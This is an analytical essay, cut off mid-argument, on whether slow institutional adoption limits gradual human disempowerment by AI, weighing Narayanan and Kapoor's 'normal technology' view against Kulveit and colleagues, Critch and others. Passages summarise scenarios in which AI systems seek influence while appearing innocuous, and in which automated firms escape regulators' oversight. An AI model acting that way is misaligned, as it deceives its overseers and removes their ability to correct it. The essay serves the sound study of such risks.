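# Does slow adoption hold back gradual human disempowerment by AI?

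## What slow failure means, and what could limit its pace

Slow failure is an AI catastrophe in which humans lose control of their institutions over years, with no single decisive event. Firms, agencies and individuals hand work and decisions to AI systems one step at a time. Most of the steps look reasonable to whoever takes them, but together they leave people unable to change where their society is heading. The best-known account of this process is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, and many writers now use its title for the idea.

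Most earlier writing on AI risk described a sudden takeover, in which a system far more capable than people gains a decisive advantage and uses it before anyone can react, often after pretending to share human aims. One system in one laboratory would be enough, so it hardly matters in this scenario how many hospitals or ministries use AI. In a slow failure, institutions come to rely on AI, so the pace depends on both how capable the systems are and how quickly firms, governments and laws incorporate them. Researchers disagree about which of these limits the pace. If adoption does, better models will change little for years, and societies may have time to respond. The next few generations of models could end the present slowness if capability is the limit instead.

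### Two early scenarios

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives an early account of slow failure. Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, observes that machine learning helps most with goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Institutions therefore steer by stand-ins for what they want, and as the systems get better at improving the stand-ins, those improvements stop serving the real aims. People notice and for a while they patch the measures. Eventually the patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and there may never be a moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his post describes "going out with a bang". Training may favour systems that seek influence, since behaving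 well is a good way to get it, and these systems stay useful and innocuous until society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off the collapse. Only the first scenario is slow failure in the strict sense, but the second needs the same long build-up of dependence.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focuses on competition. In his story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that ends up doing most of a manager's job, and companies that do not automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they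 switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims differ from their own, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Water, farmland and oxygen run down until humans die out. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Both versions end the same way, and he concludes that the pressure to produce matters more than who takes which step.

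Critch argued that companies could ruin their shareholders' drinking water even if their software served those shareholders faithfully, because boards would loosen their own control. An automated chief executive would at first check in with its board. The board would find that the meetings made the company slower than its rivals and tell the software to stop asking. Every board would want the others to keep their oversight, but none could arrange it. The production web could therefore arise without disloyal software, but only if people failed to reach an agreement that nearly all of them would want.

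Neither story has to be peaceful. A commenter under Christiano's post complained that its wording led readers to forget about armies, which by that stage would have to be robotic to be effective. Christiano's scenario also assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI", which he thought less likely the faster AI improves. If progress were very fast, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

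### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit and colleagues turned stories of this kind into a general argument about institutions in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by claiming that economies, cultures and states mostly produce things that people want. They call this alignment, a word others usually reserve for machines, and trace it to two sources. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate choices, such as voting and buying. Implicit alignment arises because these systems need human labour and thought to run, which limits how far they can neglect people. They suspect that implicit alignment contributes more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

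| System | Explicit control | What the need for people adds |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, purchases guided by values | Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, content moderation | Ideas spread through human hosts, so those that ruin their hosts tend to disappear |
| State | Elections, public consultation | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate |

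If AI systems replaced people in these roles, the need for people would disappear, and their explicit control would weaken too. A strike would put little pressure on an employer that could use machines instead. Consumers who had lost their wages would have less to spend. Citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected would rely on AI systems for advice on what the law is and how to write it, and a government with automated surveillance and police could stop a protest before it grew.

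Kulveit and colleagues add that the damage compounds. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Fixing one system can also shift the burden to another. For example, a government that taxes AI profits to pay every citizen an income supports household budgets, but it no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, and they now depend on its payments. At the end of the process, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

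The paper's closest real case for the conditional step is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so needs less from its people. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, as the argument predicts. But they still need human soldiers and officials, so they show what happens when one form of dependence weakens, and we can only infer what would happen if all forms disappeared at once.

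Kulveit and colleagues give reasons, chiefly competition, to expect institutions to adopt AI, but they do not derive how fast this would happen. They plot a simplified model in which the share of tasks not yet automated falls to zero in a fixed amount of time, so the speed is an assumption. In that model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of good pay could occur even after the process had started.

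### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while their part in economic and political decisions shrinks towards nothing. For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land and energy, supply chains for goods people use decay, and laws become too complex to follow without a machine's help. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect, because growth, crime figures and public services could all improve while it happens.

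How serious a loss of influence is depends largely on whether people can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic way to restore it. This can happen while people keep formal authority, but not while they keep effective control, the practical ability to notice, question and reverse what an AI system decides. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a reason why control might not come back. He compared AI systems to employees and argued that once a society has delegated its work to 100 billion of them, it has no other way to get the work done. He also argued that the system as a whole could block an attempt to change course, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them machines by then, would oppose the attempt.

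Some related ideas are easily confused with this one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) deals with individual users whose conversations with a chatbot leave them with distorted beliefs or with value judgments that are not really their own. It treats the process in Kulveit and colleagues as more structural and more permanent. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down a society until a catastrophic sequence of events brings irreversible collapse. The harms build gradually, but the collapse is sudden, like Christiano's bang. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses Kulveit and colleagues alongside a scheme by Bales that distinguishes domination by AI systems from incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what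 they want, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI system to set out to rule, fits disenfranchisement best.

### From a capable model to a dependent hospital

Arguments about pace often go wrong because "AI is advancing" and "AI is spreading" can each mean several things. For a model that reads chest scans, *capability* is what the model can do when someone sets it up well and gives it the task, such as finding early tumours as reliably as a radiologist. *Adoption* is a decision to use it, by one doctor or by a hospital's management. *Diffusion* is the spread of such decisions through a society, together with the changes this requires. For example, other hospitals buy the model, insurers agree to pay for its readings, regulators write rules for it and medical schools teach with it.

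*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes similar distinctions and adds a stage between capability and adoption, the building of usable products. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the sequence with software, starting with large language models, then a code editor built on them, then individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. He warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products based on it are useful. A hospital would face this problem if a model did well on a test set but could not open the hospital's image files.

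Definitions of adoption differ. Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* shaped the study of the subject, defined it, in EBSCO's summary of his theory, as full use of an innovation as the best course of action available. A hospital that is trying out the model on two wards has adopted it by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard but not by Rogers's.

The next stage is *institutional integration*, when an organisation's work or decisions depend on the system. A hospital may give every doctor a login without depending on the model for anything. Integration begins when the hospital uses the model's readings to decide which patients a surgeon sees first, or when managers stop staffing the night shift because the model covers it. If the model were switched off at that point, the queue of patients would stop moving. The *adoption lag* is the time between the capability existing and institutions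 depending on it.

Slow failure requires that institutions integrate AI on a very large scale and that human control weaken. A radiologist may have to sign every report, but her signature does not protect patients if she has forty seconds for each and nobody on the staff has read a scan without AI for ten years. In a single hospital, this is a safety problem. It would be disempowerment if it also happened in courts, banks, ministries and armies and could not be reversed.

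### The binding constraint

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the gradual scenario as a chain. AI capability leads to widespread use, use displaces people from paid work, and without pay they cannot afford what they need to survive. Use stands between capability and harm, so a society that blocks it blocks the harm. A simple rule follows. The influence of AI cannot exceed the smaller of two quantities, what the systems can do and what institutions hand over to them:

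AI influence ≤ min(what systems can do, what institutions hand over)

The smaller quantity is the *binding constraint*, the limit that sets the pace now. We can find it by asking which limit, if eased alone, would speed the process up. In an invented example, a model can read 60 of every 100 scans well enough to report them alone, but hospital rules let it report only 10. Adoption is the binding constraint here, because a better model that could handle 80 would still report only 10, while a rule that allowed 30 would triple the current model's share. If the hospital then dropped the rule entirely, the model would report 60, and only a better model could raise that figure. When the two limits are equal, easing either one alone has no effect.

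The rule simplifies in two ways. First, a hospital can hand over scans that the model reads badly, and those readings still affect patients. "What systems can do" therefore has to mean what they do well enough for the institution to keep using them, which may be a lower standard than doing it well. The second and larger problem is that the two quantities influence each other. The hospital may have set its limit at 10 because the model makes odd mistakes, in which case a more reliable model would lead the managers to raise it. Improving ability alone would then increase the pace, so ability was the real constraint even though a survey would have recorded low adoption. Low adoption figures therefore cannot settle the question. It is more informative to look at cases where only one of the two changes, either because a much better model arrives under unchanged rules or because the rules change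 and the model does not.

What limits the pace can differ between sectors. A lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, without anyone's approval, and Kulveit and colleagues count AI companions among the ways machines enter culture. A hospital needs approvals, insurance and staff who agree to the change. The constraint can also change within a sector, as it did in the example once the rule was gone.

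The main positions disagree about what limits the pace of disempowerment and how long that limit will last. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. Kulveit and colleagues, like Critch, expect competition to push institutions into handing over control even if they would rather wait. Jedlička objects that people will organise against the process, so it may branch, stall or reverse. Others think adoption is slow mainly because AI systems still lack abilities that employers need, and that it would speed up once AI systems gained them. Still others think the average pace of adoption matters little, because handover by a few pivotal institutions, such as an army, a treasury or a leading AI developer, would be enough to disempower people.

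## The case that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Kapoor make the fullest case that adoption sets the pace of AI's effects on society and will continue to do so for decades. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they doubt that a more capable model can change a society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that there are limits on the speed of invention, innovation (building products on new methods), and diffusion.

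### Speed limits at each stage

Safety slows AI down wherever a mistake can badly hurt someone. An organisation has to learn how a system behaves in conditions its designers did not foresee, and this is harder with complex models. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software drives in harder conditions and collects better data. This has taken more than two decades because developers cannot let software that drives badly practise on public roads at scale.

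Even where mistakes do little harm, organisations know a great deal that nobody has written down. An experienced claims handler may know which garages pad their bills, and a model cannot learn this by reading the company's files. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect each sector, and sometimes each organisation, to go through its own cycle of trial and correction. Privacy concerns also discourage organisations from pooling what they learn.

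People can learn some things only by experiment. To find out whether a drug works or what a new economic policy does, somebody has to try it on people, and societies limit how many such trials they allow. Even if an AI system could design a thousand drugs in an afternoon, nobody would know which ones worked until the trials were done.

Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest evidence on safety is a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", compiled for an earlier paper with Angelina Wang and others. These tools use machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes and make decisions about them, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend or a child is to be maltreated. Most run on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are rare. Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers, the design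 behind today's language models, and they conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation.

The list shows that institutions use old methods, but not that new ones would serve them better. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere in the essay that in many areas chance limits how well anyone can predict. If chance largely decides who reoffends, a transformer may predict it little better than regression does, and slow adoption would not be holding anything back.

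### Epic's sepsis model

Their best-known example comes from American hospitals. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, accounts for a third of US hospital deaths, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis.

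One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect an infection, so the model partly learned to identify patients whom doctors already suspected of having one. This makes the model look accurate on old records, but on a ward, a warning is of little use once a doctor is already suspicious.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier research on admitted patients, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that it sorted patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The antibiotics input may not be the only cause. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues,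 2026) also mentions the way Epic defined sepsis cases and the model's poor transfer between hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why institutions are wary of complex models, but it is a poor example. The original model was a penalised logistic regression, from the same family of simple methods that Narayanan and Kapoor found in most predictive tools. Hospitals were not wary of it either. Hundreds quickly installed it, although it performed poorly, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients.

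Customers' slow switch to the second version of Epic's model supports Narayanan and Kapoor better. Epic released that version, built on a more complex method, in 2022. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, and the new one did better at every system. Yet in August 2025, three years after the release, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one, by Epic's count. Some may have been waiting for evidence, since nobody had published an independent test across several health systems, but that wait is one of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

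### Factories and the electric motor

The historical argument rests on how slowly factories electrified. Edison and Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. In 1900, 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David (1990) cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electrification took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

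Factory owners had good reason to delay electrification. As History News Network explains, a single engine powered a steam factory through drive belts that all moved at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. An owner who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the same building and belts gained almost nothing. The gains came from the "unit drive", which gave every machine its own small motor. Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, describes how this let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order in which materials moved through them. Managers also had to hire and train differently, because workers had more autonomy. Industries worked out these changes by experiment, and the benefits didn't show in productivity statistics until nearly 40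 years after Edison's first power station.

AI differs from electric motors in ways that could speed up its adoption. It reaches people through computers they already own, and a firm can try it without rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even if a product reaches everyone in a day, people still need time to change how they work. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends David's comparison of computers with electrification against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. But neither reply addresses the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike motors or early computers, could help redesign work around itself. That might shorten the decades of experiment that factories needed, though electrification provides no evidence of whether it would.

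### If AI methods improved overnight

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Suppose, with invented figures, that a method takes 2 years to invent, 3 years to turn into a good product and 15 years to spread through an industry. The whole process takes 20 years, and it would still take 18 if invention were instantaneous.

This arithmetic assumes that faster invention does not change the other two figures. That is plausible for some limits, since patients in a drug trial would take as long to recover as before and legislatures would still have to debate and vote. Other limits exist partly because of faults in the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which AI agents can often do a task but not reliably enough to make a useful product. A better method could close that gap, and institutions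 might then relax their limits, which would mean that capability had been the real constraint. For example, a hospital that had limited its use of a scan-reading model only because of the model's odd mistakes would relax that limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis more simply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and a long causal chain connects the two. Many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They apply this even to AI that improves itself. The words "and should be" make the claim partly a recommendation. A rule that requires a doctor's signature restrains even a brilliant model, but only as long as people keep the rule. They also accept that parts of their framework may eventually need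 revision, and they do not try to predict what follows the world they describe. In the subtitle of an essay they list in *At a glance*, they deny that any capability threshold would bring sudden impacts.

Software engineering is their current test case, since AI has spread fastest there. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk in Persuasion, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into rough thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the writing time to zero, each project would still take two thirds as long, so an engineer could complete at most 50% more projects. He added that deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the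 time saved.

Mounk asked whether this merely reflected the present stage of the technology. Within three to ten years, he suggested, AI might learn to choose worthwhile problems and test its own code, and new companies might build themselves around AI from the start, with no old layout to replace. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement. The continued employment of engineers cannot settle it, because it fits two explanations. Companies may keep engineers because they need a person to hold responsible, which is a limit outside the model, or because AI is still bad at choosing problems and checking code, which is a limit of capability.

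### Why control would stay with people

If people eventually handed everything over to AI, slow adoption would merely postpone a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them not to, partly because a system has to prove itself in minor work before organisations trust it with important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down, and its makers would redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

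A system could behave well in minor work and badly later, as in Christiano's account of systems that seek influence. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Slow failure is a different problem because it can happen even if every system passes its trials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI displaces people largely because it does their work well. Each successful trial earns the system more responsibility, so building trust cautiously can still end in dependence, though it takes longer.

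Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to help, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Self-driving car companies with better safety records have generally done better commercially. This works when the company that causes the harm also pays for it. They concede that social media went differently. Competition pushed companies towards feeds that relied more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators acted slowly because it was hard to trace social harms to a product. The harms of gradual disempowerment look more like those of social media than like car crashes. When voters gradually lose influence over a ministry, nobody can make a software supplier pay for the loss.

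Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. Manufacturing changed in a similar way, and people who once worked with their hands now program robots and monitor assembly lines. They prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. If a person had to approve every decision, they argue, in most settings that person would start approving decisions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. Their methods could preserve effective human control with far fewer people than approving every decision would require. But someone must still be able to judge what the monitors report, and the organisation must be able to keep working after an AI system is stopped. Narayanan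 and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, and they rely on the resulting risks to hold companies back.

### The prediction about persuasion

Supervising AI would be harder if it could outthink or persuade its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can far outperform people at only a few mental tasks, such as chess, because chance limits performance at many others and people are already close to that limit. Their two testable predictions were that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They were most confident in these predictions when comparing AI with teams of people using simple automated tools.

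*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of persuasion so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a neutral chat about something else.

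| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached over two four-hour sessions, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their scores did not improve significantly. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It tied with the coached group only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to the number of checkable claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed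 and 12 when slowed. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

At least for text, these results contradict the idea that skilled people already persuade about as well as anyone could. They also undermine a supporting claim in the essay, that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, because speed appears to have made most of the difference here.

These results do not contradict the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it, because people give up nothing when they change their opinion of a policy in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment, in which people gave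 up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The debaters also did not work in teams or use tools during the conversations, where the researchers had disabled copying and pasting.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Small shifts of opinion over many conversations could still be enough for gradual disempowerment, even if no single conversation led anyone to act against an obvious interest, but nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their setting, where people sat through a median of 14 minutes of argument,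 is hard to reproduce outside a paid study. A highly persuasive system still has to reach people and hold their attention, so these findings fit the view that capability alone does not bring influence.

### The prediction about forecasting

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting competitions, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, on a changing set of questions called ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Other AI systems took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence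 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The prediction was that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* trained people, so a tie does not refute it. If chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and the best people are already near that limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop gaining. A clear and lasting lead would refute the prediction, but one cup is weak evidence of such a lead. *Telling the Future's Tetlock Among the Machines (2026)*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. The cup also did not isolate geopolitics, since it covered many kinds of question, including whether governments would restrict data centres, and it did not pit the winner against a coordinated team of experts. However, the win is harder to dismiss because some of the human entrants may well have had AI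 help, which top forecasters already use for research.

Governments usually most need to know what will happen *if* they do something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that experts still judged it worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Some institutions are buying AI forecasts anyway. A co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds buy fastest because they can move quickly when they expect to make money. The same article reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government. An official can consult a forecast without redesigning a department, so this use of AI may escape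 some of the delays that slowed factories' switch to electricity.

Even if both predictions clearly failed, the argument about pace would mostly hold, because hospitals would still have to test their tools and firms would still have to reorganise. Their failure would do more to weaken the argument about control, which depends on people with AI tools being able to keep up with the systems they oversee.

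### Serious harm, but probably not existential

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the dangers that deserve most attention include job losses, inequality, concentrated power, a weaker press, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They consider these harms extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They relate them to Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulating risk. Her account relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about "the current path of capitalism".

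Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue separately for that last judgment, so it depends on the rest of their case. Slow diffusion alone cannot support it, because a society that hands over control in fifty years has still handed it over. The judgment also needs either the argument that people will keep control or the hope that people will use the extra time to correct course. To help them do so, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies they group under "resilience": support for the free press and fair labour markets, more technical expertise in government, and early warning systems.

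"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This limit is reasonable for most of the paper's purposes, but gradual disempowerment depends heavily on what happens in armies. Kulveit and colleagues count a government's need for human soldiers among the main reasons it cannot ignore its citizens, and the paper does not estimate how long that need will last.

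## The case that competition forces adoption, and the case that societies will resist

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow an organisation that is trying to change, but don't protect it from a rival that has already changed. Kulveit and colleagues build much of their case on this competitive pressure. They expect managers, officials and ordinary people to have good reasons to hand more over to AI, and argue that those who refuse "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". If so, the delays postpone disempowerment but don't prevent it. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account treats people as onlookers. He expects strikes, protest movements and political conflict to redirect the spread of AI, and perhaps to stop it in some places.

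### Why firms would adopt

Competition between firms is the most familiar incentive to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and the use of resources, so firms will want to delegate authority to them as well as routine tasks. For example, one fruit wholesaler might let software place orders overnight, while another has a manager approve each order in the morning, by which time prices have risen. The second firm loses money unless the manager catches enough expensive mistakes to make up for the higher prices. When the software makes many such mistakes, the careful firm wins, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. As the software improves, the manager's review adds expense and saves little. The pressure to drop oversight therefore depends on how reliable AI is as well as on competition.

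AI labour is also easy to copy. Training a radiologist takes years, but a hospital can run another copy of a model for the price of the computing. The copies work day and night, and their developer can update them all at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour businesses that can grow in this way. Each organisation's way of working must still be learned, so copying helps most when many workplaces are alike. A chain of 200 similar clinics could solve a problem at one and use the solution at the rest.

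Employers also face more rules when they hire people than when they buy software, including minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions. If a clerk earns $50,000 and her employer pays another $8,000 in contributions (both figures are invented), software that does the same work saves money at any price below $58,000. Jedlička points to binding rules on AI in both the European Union and China, so Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they say that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum". But a rule about what a chatbot may say does not require employers to pay social security contributions when they use software.

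People can start investing less in human skills before AI does the work well, because they expect that it soon will. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A medical student who expects software to read scans by the time she qualifies may choose surgery instead of radiology. Her hospital, expecting the same, closes two training posts. Ten years later it has too few radiologists and has to depend on the software, even if the software reads scans less well than trained radiologists would.

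Shortages should counteract this by raising the pay of the remaining radiologists and attracting students. But a student drawn by high pay this year will take years to qualify, and by then the hospital may have reorganised around the software. Disinvestment is also hard to measure, since employers may train fewer people simply because AI already does the work beginners used to do. A fall in applications and training budgets in occupations where AI still performs badly would be a clearer sign of it.

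### New firms in place of old ones

An insurer with forty years of procedures may need a decade to reorganise around AI. A new insurer can use AI to handle claims from its first day and hire people only for what the AI can't do. If it charges less, customers will move to it, and the industry will adopt AI even if hardly any of the established firms change.

This takes time too. Suppose that firms built around AI start with 1% of an industry's sales and older firms have 99%, and that the ratio of new firms' sales to old firms' sales grows by a fixed proportion *g* each year. The new firms have half the market when the ratio has grown from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

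| Yearly growth of the ratio | Years until new firms have half the market |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 7 |

If new firms using AI have only a small advantage, they would replace older firms no faster than factories adopted electricity. If the advantage is large, they could replace older firms before most of them finish reorganising. The size of the advantage depends on what AI can do, but how quickly customers can act on it varies by industry. People can switch photo apps in a minute, while a new hospital needs a building, a licence and contracts with insurers, and a tax office has no competitors.

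A new company with few employees and a lot of software is weak evidence of replacement. It may attract customers because its investors cover its losses, or it may serve people whom older firms never wanted. Better evidence would be customers leaving older firms because AI made the new ones cheaper or better, and the older firms shrinking instead of copying them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking some related measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. Their proposal does not show that replacement is under way.

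The rise of the corporation is a partial precedent. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) points out that the corporation flourished in the Industrial Revolution because no other institution could raise the capital that industry needed. The paper adds that the corporation had help, for example from British fire insurance companies. A firm built around AI would also need insurance, bank accounts and courts that enforce its contracts, so even if it escaped its own industry's habits, it might still have to wait for slower institutions. Critch's production web avoids this problem, but only once a large part of the economy is automated.

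### Why governments would adopt

Rivalry between states is the closest thing governments face to market competition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries relying on people for defence or economic planning may lose ground to those that give AI more power, and that the advantages of moving first encourage early adoption. They also expect governments to want cheaper administration. Software can process cases at any hour and apply a new policy the same way everywhere.

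A government might adopt AI to gain more control, even if AI did the work no better than people. Human officials form factions, take bribes and sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems would do none of this, provided the government succeeded in controlling them. A ruler who feared a mutiny might prefer AI guards to more skilled human guards who could refuse orders. Poor performance usually slows adoption, but it would do so much less when a government wants AI for control.

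Kulveit and colleagues argue that network effects also push people to adopt AI in cultural life. As more conversation, news and entertainment pass through AI systems, a person who avoids them misses more of what other people are doing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this dependence to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

They also claim that gains in one area bring influence in another. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could pay for lobbying and advertising that make workers easier to replace, then spend the extra profit on more of both. This is part of their explanation for why people would not simply notice what was happening and stop it. Governments can restrain companies and public opinion can restrain governments, but the same connections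 allow companies to influence both.

### Jedlička's missing mechanisms

Jedlička objects that all the feedback in this account reinforces the process, and he wants scenarios to include feedback that hinders it too. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation and explain why they expect both to weaken. But they say much less about how hard people would fight before that happened, or where they might win.

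Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues neglect, first, how people interpret a technology. People respond to what they believe about it, and their response can change what happens. He uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it. Kulveit and colleagues had already included one self-fulfilling belief like the bank run, anticipatory disinvestment, though it speeds adoption up. Jedlička adds that a prediction can also defeat itself, because people who expect AI to take control may organise to prevent it. Such anticipation could become powerful enough to redirect AI's development or use, a point he calls the "social singularity", and he thinks this could happen before any technical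 breakthrough.

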